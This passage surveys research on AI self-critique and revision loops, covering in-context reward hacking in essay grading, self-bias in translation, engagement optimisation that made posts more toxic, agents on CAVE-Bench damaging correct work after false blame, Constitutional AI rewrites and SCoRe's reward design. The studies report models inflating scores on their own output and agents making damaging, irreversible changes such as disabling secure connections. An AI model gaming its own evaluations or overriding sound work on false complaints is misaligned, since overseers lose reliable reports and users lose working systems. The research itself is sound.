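*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of in-context reward hacking. The experiment put 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications through five rounds of critique and rewriting. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both judged and rewrote the essays. As judge, it scored grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality from 1 to 10, and suggested improvements.

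The researchers also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds, which gave four settings and 92 runs per model.

Two sets of scores from outside the loop served as comparisons. Three people graded each essay using the same rubric, one essay at a time, and none of them graded two versions from the same run. A second model judge, identical to the first, also scored each essay without the history, and its scores did not affect the rewriting.

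With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewrites much higher than the humans did. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For the other qualities, the human scores either stopped improving after the first round or fell in the last few rounds.

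In one run, the judge complained that a student's essay about a choral speaking team that missed practice lacked vivid sensory description. The first rewrite mostly rearranged what was there. For example, "Muddy water clung to my pants as I made each step" became "Each step splashed muddy water onto my pants". But the judge then praised the vivid sensory descriptions and raised the score for detail from 5 to 8.

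The original essay ended with a joke about the team's success. The second rewrite added two general sentences about trust and leadership after the joke, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third rewrite repeated the second word for word, but the judge lowered the score for detail from 9 to 7, so some of the change in such scores is noise.

### Why the shared history mattered

The judge without the history gave scores close to the human ones, even though it was the same model as the author and the judge inside the loop. Something in the conversation must therefore have contributed to the inflated scores. This complicates the explanation Jane Pan and colleagues favour, that author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. Perhaps a judge that sees its own complaint followed by a rewrite gives credit for the attempt, but the experiment did not test this.

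The judge's scores diverged from the human graders' scores when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per setting, the study could have missed a smaller gap. The result is hard to explain, because the mismatched pairs saw more rounds in total than the pairs in which each role saw one.

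The effect was weaker with GPT-4. In the loop, it still scored outputs higher than humans did, but the human scores also rose in later rounds. Both models date from 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

### Engagement and toxicity

In a separate 2024 experiment, Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues had a model repeatedly refine Twitter posts to make them more engaging. According to Jane Pan and colleagues, the experiment used simulated readers, and the posts became more toxic as the model refined them.

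A more accurate measure of engagement would not have solved this problem, because hostile posts can attract attention. The loop raised its score while damaging a quality the score did not measure, much as the refund message became warmer and briefer but lost its order number.

### Self-bias over ten rounds

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, studied self-bias, a model's tendency to overrate its own output. For n outputs, they define it as the average difference between the model's score and the true score:

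bias = (1/n) Σ (model's score − true score)

Six models refined their own work for up to ten rounds. In the main task, they translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model listed the errors in its translation and subtracted one point for a minor error and five for a major one, to a minimum of −25. The loop kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher.

The true scores came mostly from an automatic comparison with a correct translation. One graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations per model from the beginning and end of the loop. The table shows the bias calculated from those human scores.

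| Model | Bias at the start | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

None of the three models produced measurably better translations by the end, so the bias grew because they scored their own translations higher. GPT-3.5 had little room to get worse, since the maximum is 25.

In one example, a Yoruba sentence described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes. Its two rewrites changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but kept the rats and the reversed diagnosis. Humans scored the three versions −11, −12 and −11, while GPT-4 scored them −11, −10 and 0 (a perfect score). When a program with access to the correct translation pointed out the errors, GPT-4 fixed nearly all of them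 in two rounds.

The rewrites did score higher on another automatic measure of fluency and clarity. A model may mistake these qualities for accuracy, especially when the text is in its own style. Xu and colleagues tested this by having three models paraphrase translations from a different system. The paraphrases were less accurate than the original translations, but the models treated them as improvements.

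Bias can also grow even if a model doesn't prefer its own style. If scores contain random errors, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring draft tends to keep drafts that were scored too high by chance. In a test with no rewriting, Xu and colleagues had Llama-2-7B score several of its own translations and choose the best. Its bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found the same optimistic bias in newer loops that generate and select candidates. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 test items that the loop had never used removed the bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error in that gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This scoring took about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself.

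### Different definitions of the failure

The three experiments from 2024 measured different things.

| Experiment | What it compared | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | The evaluator's scores and human scores on the same rubric | The two diverge as the rounds continue |
| Engagement | The quality the loop pursued and one it ignored | The first improves and the second gets worse |
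| Self-bias | A model's scores for its own output and the true scores | The model overrates its work by a growing amount |

A model's self-bias can grow even while its output improves. In another test by Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had to write a text using about 30 given concepts. The share of its texts that used all of them rose from about 2% to 20% in five rounds, but its own estimate rose faster, so its bias grew. The essay experiment is stronger evidence of harm because people judged the later GPT-3.5 essays to be worse.

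*COBALT* (2026) uses "in-context reward hacking" more broadly, to include cases where a coding model follows incorrect test results and departs from the intended behaviour. It found many such cases, even in the latest models of early 2026. The test results were deliberately wrong, so the experiment measures how well a model resists bad feedback more than how much it favours its own work.

### Evidence from newer models

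No study has yet shown the full effect in current frontier models. Newer studies confirm parts of the mechanism, but unlike the essay experiment, none of those below compares a loop's own scores with human scores over several rounds.

The largest recent gap between the critic's score and quality comes from training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths problems to produce answers that it would itself accept as correct. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou had the model answer without writing out its reasoning. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. In a test with written reasoning, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only about 9 points.

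Zhou also tested whether a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges would catch the errors. The panel accepted an answer only if all three agreed, yet it still passed 55% of the wrong answers. A separate critic can therefore miss the same errors as the writer, even if a different company trained it. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the given one, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. Zhou found the same overall pattern without training, when a model generated several answers and a judge selected the best.

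In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) tested a self-scoring loop with no training. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into HTML, then scored and revised its output seven times. A program also scored each version from 0 to 1 against the correct table. The program's average score fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and hardly changed on 272 tables from more varied documents.

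Better versions often appeared during revision, but the model could not reliably identify them. On the financial tables, choosing the version it scored highest gave worse results on average than keeping the first output. It gave equal scores to 42% of the pairs of tables that clearly differed in quality. In a smaller comparison, quality fell by the same amount when the rewriting prompt omitted the critique, so the rewriting itself seems to have caused the damage. This loop failed because its scores carried too little information, which is a different problem from scores that rise as quality falls.

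Comparing two versions directly can also mislead, because the judge may favor the one it sees second. *Reels-RSI* (2026) used a loop to try to improve a system for making explainer videos, and a judge model compared videos from the old and new versions. The judge preferred the new version in all 48 comparisons where that version came second, but in only 14 of the 24 where it came first. When the judge scored the videos separately, the new version was 0.8 points ahead on a scale from 20 to 100, a difference that could easily be chance.

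A model judge can still be better than none. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compared a loop that stopped when a judge found no improvement with one that kept rewriting. GPT-4 preferred the judged loop's outputs in up to 72.5% of comparisons, though the advantage appeared only after several rounds. The result does not show that people would have agreed with GPT-4.

Some apparent self-preference may also come from questions that are hard to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared how often judges wrongly chose their own answer with how often they wrongly chose another model's. With this fairer baseline, only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

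Strong current models still show the problem in practical work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, in which models preferred their own output to better human work. This does not show that the preference grows with repeated revision, but a self-refinement loop that relies on such a judge could reject a better version written by a person and keep the model's own.

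## False complaints and damage to correct work

A model that overrates its own work may still abandon it as soon as someone complains. A message such as "find the bug and fix it" implies that there is a bug. If the work is already correct, the best reply is that the model found no bug, but a model inclined to agree will look for something to change. Researchers call this inclination sycophancy, and it leads to overcorrection, a change to something that was already right. The complaint can come from a person, another agent or the model's own earlier notes.

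A complaint is still evidence, since people complain more often about bad work than good work. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, separates what an agent knew before a complaint from what the complaint adds. In terms of odds:

odds that the work is right = odds before the complaint × (chance of this complaint if the work is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

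Suppose tests make an agent 95% sure that its code is correct, and it then receives a vague complaint that is four times as likely when code is wrong as when it is correct. The odds that the code is correct fall from 19:1 to 4.75:1, or about 83%. The agent should check again or ask which case failed, but it has no reason to start rewriting.

A false complaint can lead a model to reject correct work. Bui had five Gemini models judge whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, then told them it was wrong without naming a failing case. Their confidence fell by roughly the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. They reversed their verdict on 12.2% of the requirements that it did meet.

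### Reviews that reject correct programs

Asking a model for a fix can have a similar effect even when nobody has complained. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated an earlier study by Jin and Chen with six newer models, which checked short Python and Java programs against written requirements. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain any fault and propose a fix.

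The original study found much higher average rejection rates (41.9% and 60.7%) than the newer models had on the same programs with the same scoring (14.9% and 20.3%). Farrag mentions that models may make needless edits because they agree with the premise of a request, but did not test this. Asking only for an explanation produced more than half of the increase, so the request for a fix cannot be the whole cause.

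Some of the rejections were justified. Farrag found real defects in 79 programs that had passed an initial check of the labels. With corrected labels, the false rejection rates fell to 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and fix.

Farrag then ran 406 of the edits that models had proposed for programs labelled correct. Of these, 335 still passed the tests, 50 failed and 21 did not run, so 17.5% of the edits broke the program. Excluding programs that turned out to be defective, 35 of 121 edits (28.9%) broke the program. Because this sample is smaller, the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 14% to 44%.

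In the same review process, when models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. At these rates, a loop that applied every proposed edit would break about 1.7% of correct programs and repair about 92% of buggy ones. It would therefore repair more programs than it broke unless more than about 98% were already correct. The balance could be worse in larger projects, where faults are harder to find and tests cover less of the code.

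Being able to run code did not prevent false rejections. OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, rejected 26 of 143 programs labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version. Running the corrected version could show that the fix worked, but not that the original program was broken.

A justified complaint can also lead to unnecessary changes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on programs with a known minimal repair and measured how much the models changed beyond that repair. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, repaired 82.3% of the programs, but its excess changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

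### CAVE-Bench and false accusations

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) introduced CAVE-Bench, which tests what agents do when someone falsely blames their work for a later problem. It has 365 tasks in six areas, including coding, file management and banking. Before the accusation arrives, each scored run has reached a state that the researchers verified as correct. The agent can read records that explain why the work is as it is, but the fact that would settle the dispute is in a system it cannot access. It should therefore leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

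A program measures harm by replaying a fixed set of later events on the work the agent leaves behind. In one task, the work is code that divides sums of money without losing a cent, and the program runs 17 divisions with it. The original code gets all 17 right. If the agent damages only the part that handles even splits, 12 fail, and the harm score is 12/17. A complete rewrite that handles all 17 correctly counts as harmless.

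Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. MiniMax M2.7 had the highest damage rate, at 60.06% of runs. The table shows results for eight of the models, and its last column gives the share of damaging runs in which the agent had first cited evidence that supported the work.

| Model | Runs that damaged correct work | Damaging runs with supporting evidence cited first |
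|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% | 59% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.8% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.0% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.1% | 11% |

Weaker models usually accepted the blame and made the damaging change. Stronger models did less damage overall, but when they did damage the work, they had often found good reasons to leave it alone. This is partly because they cited such evidence in nearly all their runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 93% of runs and damaged the work in only 8% of those. Evidence therefore seems to help, but agents do not always act on it.

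In one task, a manager blamed an approved security certificate setting for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but it removed the setting anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the provider to check. GPT-5.6 Sol had also performed best in the tests of exact feedback, so a model that carries out corrections well may still misjudge which ones to carry out.

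Agents also damaged work they had just checked. They did damage in 38.5% of runs when they had built and verified the work in the same session, and in 34.6% when they had inherited it with saved evidence. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 17.5% and 6.4%. This matters for self-critique loops because the draft is always recent. The two groups used different tasks, which may explain some of the difference, and the four weakest models did less damage to their own recent work than to inherited work.

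The amount of damage also depended on the software around the model. Grok 4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another coding agent. MiniMax M3, however, did less damage outside Claude Code than in it.

Mao and colleagues then tested protections with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. The most effective was a gate that checked for signs that the agent had accepted false blame or ignored evidence. When it found them, it blocked the next irreversible action until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or the user confirmed the request. The gate cut average harm by 74%, from 34.4% of replayed events to 8.9%. A written rule requiring the same kind of evidence cut harm by 67% without blocking any actions.

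Every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so an agent that refused to change anything would get a perfect harm score. The results therefore cannot show how often the gate would delay a justified repair.

### Doubts in an agent's own notes

In some CAVE-Bench tasks, doubts about correct work appeared in notes presented as the agent's own rather than in accusations from a person. These notes did much less damage. On average, about 5% of replayed events failed, compared with 38% when a person blamed the agent directly.

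Notes that set a general attitude can greatly increase false complaints. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents used notes from earlier interactions when judging a user's work. Without notes, they claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With notes about being rigorous, the rate rose to 64.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53.9% for Claude Fable 5. Notes about empathy instead led agents to endorse users' mistakes. About 92% of the rigour notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work. A critic with such a rule in its memory could keep finding faults in a finished draft.

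### Recording what has been tested

In October 2026, Bui tested a way to protect finished work without ignoring complaints. Before reading the user's next message, the agent privately lists its main claims about the work, its confidence in each and the checks that support them. If the complaint is vague and the agent is confident, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint names a specific fault, the agent checks for that fault and changes the work only if the check finds an error.

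In one session, the agent added a feature for handling web cookies, and the code passed all 153 hidden tests. A simulated user then wrote that the cookie handling "doesn't seem right" and asked the agent to redo it. The usual agent apologised and rewrote the code, which caused three tests to fail. The agent that kept a record had noted that the cookie handling passed a test, so it left the code alone and asked which case needed changing.

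The table gives the results when simulated users made mistaken complaints during coding sessions.

| Gemini model | Edits after mistaken complaints, usual agent | Edits, with a record | Tasks passed, usual agent | Tasks passed, with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 54% | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 3.5 Flash | 56% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 3.6 Flash | 75% | 46% | 45% | 25% |
| 3.8 Flash | 80% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
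| 4.0 Argon | 58% | 23% | 30% | 35% |

The rate of needless edits fell from 56–80% to 23–50% for four of the five models, but the smallest model did not benefit. Only the two strongest models completed more tasks, perhaps because the weaker ones recorded confidence in code that was unfinished or wrong. With 20 tasks per model, or 40 for Argon, some of these differences could be due to chance. Most needless edits did no measured damage. The usual 3.8 Flash agent edited files after 16 of 20 mistaken complaints but broke a working requirement only once.

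The agent has to write the record before it reads the complaint. In a separate test, users wrongly criticised 75 correct reports and calculations. The usual agent spoiled 41 of them, agents that wrote the record after reading the complaint spoiled 34, and agents that wrote it beforehand spoiled 9. Bui attributes this difference to agents writing records that agree with objections they have already read. The agents that wrote the record beforehand also fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 for the usual agent.

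Even when an agent writes a record early, a complaint can still enter the record if the conversation continues. In one session, an agent kept its correct code after a vague complaint but then listed that complaint in its next record as evidence that the code needed revision. After a second complaint, it rewrote the code, and the new version met only one of the six goals the original had met.

### The cost of standing firm

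A simpler remedy is to instruct the agent to stand firm unless it receives new evidence, but Bui warns that such rules also keep it from acting on valid bug reports. In a test with unfinished code, 3.5 Flash with this rule made no edit after 6 of 11 valid reports. When instead told to review its own work before replying, it made no edit after 7 of 10. The agent with a record tried to fix the code after all 11 of its valid reports, and the usual agent did so after all 14. Both completed the same share of tasks.

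Recording claims can also make an agent too reluctant to change its work. 3.8 Flash left finished code unedited after 10 of 26 valid complaints when it had recorded its claims, compared with 4 of 24 when it had not. It still completed more tasks with a record (14 of 53) than without one (7 of 52). In a financial analysis test, where first answers were often wrong and most replies contained useful hints, recording claims first lowered the same model's pass rate from 74% to 42%. A record makes an agent more likely to keep its beliefs, right or wrong, so recording works best when those beliefs rest on an actual test.

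Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models. The users were simulated, and their mistaken complaints were usually brief. Real complaints often mix valid and mistaken points, which would be harder to separate.

### How a model can be both stubborn and too yielding

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that models often ignore correct feedback. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same model can have both tendencies. The main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's choice, disagreed with it or gave no answer. The researchers either showed Gemma its first answer or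 hid it.

Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first choice was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the answer was visible and it received no advice. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence, although this gave it no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. On an easy task, Gemma usually rejected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

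Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have by the rules of probability, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. Even when the adviser was supposedly no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched to the opposing answer unless its initial confidence was above 77%. Such advice contains no information, so it should not have changed Gemma's confidence.

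A model can be too slow to change its answer when it rereads it and too quick to change it when someone disagrees. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this behaviour has two separate causes, a tendency to stay consistent with an answer the model can see it gave and an excessive sensitivity to contradiction. Sycophancy alone would not explain why the model is more likely to change its answer when that answer is hidden.

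In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to repeat a failed command when the command and its error message stayed in the conversation. Most of the effect came from having the command's text available to copy, regardless of what the error message said.

The two tendencies can also partly cancel out. When Gemma could see its answer and the advice opposed it, it changed its answer 39.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden, and on average it remained slightly overconfident. The agents in CAVE-Bench could also see their work, but many damaged it. Most of them faced an accusation and a request to act, which may influence a model more than another model's opinion on a question with two possible answers.

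## Training models to critique and revise

Gates and written rules can restrain a model that accepts false criticism, but training can change the model itself. Developers can use a critique-and-rewrite loop to produce better examples, then train a model on them to write good outputs at the first attempt. They can also train the model to revise by rewarding good revisions.

### Critique and rewriting in Constitutional AI

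In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a loop of critique and rewriting to make an Anthropic assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful replies. Instead, they wrote 16 principles about harm, which they called a constitution. Each principle contains one instruction for the critique and another for the rewrite.

The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful, so it often complies with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The program then picks a principle at random and asks the model what is harmful about its reply. The model answers that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. The program then asks it to remove the harmful content, and the model writes a new reply that advises against hacking. The program repeats this for four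 rounds, picking a principle at random each time.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts. They then paired the original prompts with the rewrites from every round, left out the critiques, and trained a new model on the pairs. The new model learned to give replies like the rewrites straight away. In a second stage, it wrote two replies to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one. Those choices helped train a scoring model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

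Bai and colleagues scored the replies after each round with models trained on human preferences, though they warn that these scores are less reliable when high. Harmlessness rose with every rewrite, while helpfulness fell. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. Critiques made a clear difference only for smaller models. The largest model's rewrites were about as harmless without critiques, and the critiques it wrote were often inaccurate or overstated.

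### What the rewrites did to helpfulness

Some of the fall in helpfulness was intended. The prompts were attempts to get harmful help, and a reply without instructions for stealing is less helpful to someone who wants to steal. But rewrites can also lose information that an honest reader would want.

One of the paper's examples shows self-critique both improving a reply and damaging it. A user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model gave practical tips. Its first rewrite described stealing as unethical and illegal, and suggested assistance programmes and food banks. In its second critique, the model called this reply perfect, but the loop continued. In the third, it asked for a statement that theft is illegal, which was already there. In the fourth, it objected that discussing illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the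 request suggested a child. The final rewrite no longer mentioned that stealing is illegal, which all three earlier rewrites had included.

Bai and colleagues protected the model's helpfulness mainly through steps outside the rewriting loop. They added about 270,000 ordinary helpful replies to the training data and used human judgments of helpfulness in the second stage. They also reworded some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies. In the final tests, they told human judges to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless.

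These measures only partly worked. Judges found the model trained on rewrites less helpful than models trained with human feedback. The second stage made it much more harmless with little further loss of helpfulness, but too much training made it use stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Smaller models had more trouble with the method. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applies it to Llama 3-8B and reports a 40% improvement in harmlessness, a 9% drop in helpfulness and signs of model collapse, in which a model degrades after training on its own poor outputs. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), critiques by Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often missed the harm, and some suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

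### Repairing failed attempts for use as training data

Constitutional AI trained on rewrites without checking each one. In *Re-ReST*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept only the rewrites that passed an outside check. They wanted to train an agent on its own successful attempts, but a weak agent rarely succeeds on hard tasks.

The agent typically attempts each training task three times, and the environment, such as a game or a set of tests, determines whether each attempt succeeds. Successful attempts go into the training data. A second model, the reflector, receives each failed attempt with the environment's feedback and writes a corrected version, which enters the data only if it succeeds. The reflector is trained on pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task. After training, the agent works without the reflector.

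| Task and model | Before training | Trained on its own successes | Trained on successes and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-2-7B | 8.9 | 37.3 | 51.4 |
| HotPotQA, Llama-2-13B | 20.0 | 27.6 | 29.6 |
| MBPP, CodeLlama-13B | 48.6 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

The largest gain was on ALFWorld, where the reflector raised the share of usable training samples from 11.2% to 48.0%. The two-point gain on HotPotQA was only ten questions out of 500, which could be chance. Without the reflector, the agent solved fewer training tasks than with it, even when allowed up to six attempts per task.

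Dou and colleagues also tried the reflector on new HotPotQA questions without an answer key. It revised three answers to each question, whether or not they were right. A vote among the three originals and their revisions scored 32.0%, compared with 30.8% for a vote among six independent answers. With the answer key, the same combination reached 36.8%, so most of the possible benefit depended on knowing which answers were wrong.

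### Why imitating corrections fails

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether a model can learn to revise by imitating good corrections. Their model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, attempted each of 500 competition maths problems, was told that its solution might contain an error, and tried again.

The paper that introduced SCoRe compared that method with training on two kinds of examples: the model's own successful corrections, and wrong answers paired with right ones to the same problem. It also tested adding examples in which both answers were right. The repair and harm rates below are calculated from the paper's published results.

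| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Its own corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12 | 35 |
| Its own corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11 | 7 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
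| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2 |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the model often learned to leave its answer unchanged. This lowered the harm rate, but in the most extreme case the model corrected no wrong answers. Second, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed the model's first answers. As training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

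Reinforcement learning can solve the second problem because the model practises on its current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for a correct second answer, it again learned not to change its first answer. On the training problems, giving the best possible first answer and repeating it earns as much reward as correcting a bad one.

### How SCoRe rewards improvement

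SCoRe avoids this with two stages. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers move away from those of the original model:

r₂ − β × (difference between the new and original models' first answers)

Here β is a large weight. Since the model can't earn the reward by improving its first answer, it has to learn to improve the second.

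The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress, so the second answer earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The paper recommends a value of α above 1. With α = 2, the rewards for the second answer are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

When the reward for the first answer is included, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. A model could in principle raise its total reward by deliberately answering wrongly first and then correcting itself. There is no sign that this happened, since first answers were 60.0% accurate with or without the bonus.

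After training, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 7 problems (1.4%), down from 79 (15.8%). The number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 23 to 29, so most of the improvement in revision came from spoiling fewer right answers. At the new rates, revision would help any model that starts below about 86% accuracy, compared with 24% before.

The original model's high harm rate may be partly due to a prompt that suggested its answer contained an error. With Self-Refine's prompts, the same model changed correct answers to wrong ones on only 4.2% of the problems, though SCoRe did so on even fewer.

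On programming problems, the gain came mainly from fixing wrong answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro, trained with SCoRe on MBPP, was tested on HumanEval, where its score rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. It changed a wrong answer to a correct one on 15.2% of the problems and a correct answer to a wrong one on 3.0%, compared with 7.9% and 4.9% for the untrained model.

SCoRe also did better than voting alone, which is a harder baseline to beat. Voting among 32 independent solutions to each maths problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once for the same total of 32, and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

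Both stages seem to matter, although the evidence is limited. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points between answers with the full method, compared with 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. The full method's lead over either variant amounts to about ten problems. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, so the results may not apply to longer loops. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training over several attempts had no clear advantage over ordinary training when models had several tries, and gave worse results when they had one.

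### Agent-Reflex and recovery from faults

An agent also has to recover when a tool fails or a user intervenes. *Reflexion* handles failure by adding text to the prompt. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to recover without this added text.

The researchers built 557 simulated environments based on widely used online tool services. Each had a database, working tools and programs that checked whether a task was complete. They collected 24,510 real error messages, sorted them into eight kinds, such as timeouts and missing permissions, and inserted similar errors into about a fifth of the tool results. Nine models attempted the tasks. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared successes with failures on the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules. One rule for a research tool is to recheck its records after every step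 and never guess missing values.

In the second stage, Qwen3-8B practised with these rules. It resumed a failed attempt from the first mistake, restarted the task, or received a correction from a simulated user. Dong and colleagues kept only the runs that completed the task and deleted the rules from the training text. The simulated users sometimes gave deliberately wrong advice so that obeying them was not always right.

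The third stage was reinforcement learning, and a quarter of the attempts contained faults. The program rewarded completed tasks. It also had the model reassess how likely each token of its attempt was when given the relevant rule, and training then favoured the tokens that the rule made more likely.

The table compares four agents built on Qwen3-8B. EnvScaler trains agents in simulated environments but does not teach reflection.

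| Agent | Five tool-use tests | Tests with faulty tools and unclear users |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| With *Reflexion* prompts | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| EnvScaler | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 29.1 |

Agent-Reflex reuses EnvScaler's tasks in its third stage, so more than half of its gain on the tool-use tests may come from practice in simulated environments. Its advantage was larger when faults occurred. Faults derailed 28.5% of its runs, compared with 44.8% of EnvScaler's and 56.1% of the original model's.

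Removing any type of practice lowered the scores on the faulty tests, and practice at repairing a mistake where it occurred mattered most. Dong and colleagues did not measure how often the agent damages correct work after a false complaint. Training with some bad advice might help, but their results don't show whether it does.

### Answer drift

A reasoning model can also abandon a right answer before it finishes its first response. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this answer drift in *Know When to Stop*. A reasoning trace has drifted if its final candidate answer is wrong but at least one earlier candidate was right. Most reflections only confirm the previous answer, so drift is the less common case in which they do harm.

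Ordinary training handles drift badly. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of traces for each problem, and every token in a trace gets the same credit or blame, depending on how the trace's reward compares with the group's average. If the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, training also discourages the reasoning that reached it. Training can also encourage undesirable behaviour. *C3* (2026) found that, in one agent's training, 29% of the tokens in passages flagged as undesirable still received positive credit.

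DASH, a method from July 2026, divides a reasoning trace at each candidate answer. It rewards segments that lead to a right candidate and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. If the right answer is 15 and the candidates are 12, 15 and 12, DASH rewards the reasoning between the first 12 and 15 and penalises the reasoning after 15. That penalty grows as the segment continues, up to three times its initial size. The reward for confirming a right answer shrinks with each repetition, so the model gains little reward from continuing to check.

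A trace that drifted also gets partial credit as a whole:

reward = reward for a wrong answer + δ(1 − length after drifting ÷ total length)

The constant δ sets the maximum credit, so a trace that reaches the answer and then drifts from it ranks above one that never reaches it, but below one that stays with it.

Lee and colleagues tested DASH on four sets of maths problems, mostly with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Average accuracy rose from 56.95% to 57.48% when they added DASH to GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% when they added it to a variant called Dr. GRPO. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained more, from 45.35% to 49.48%.

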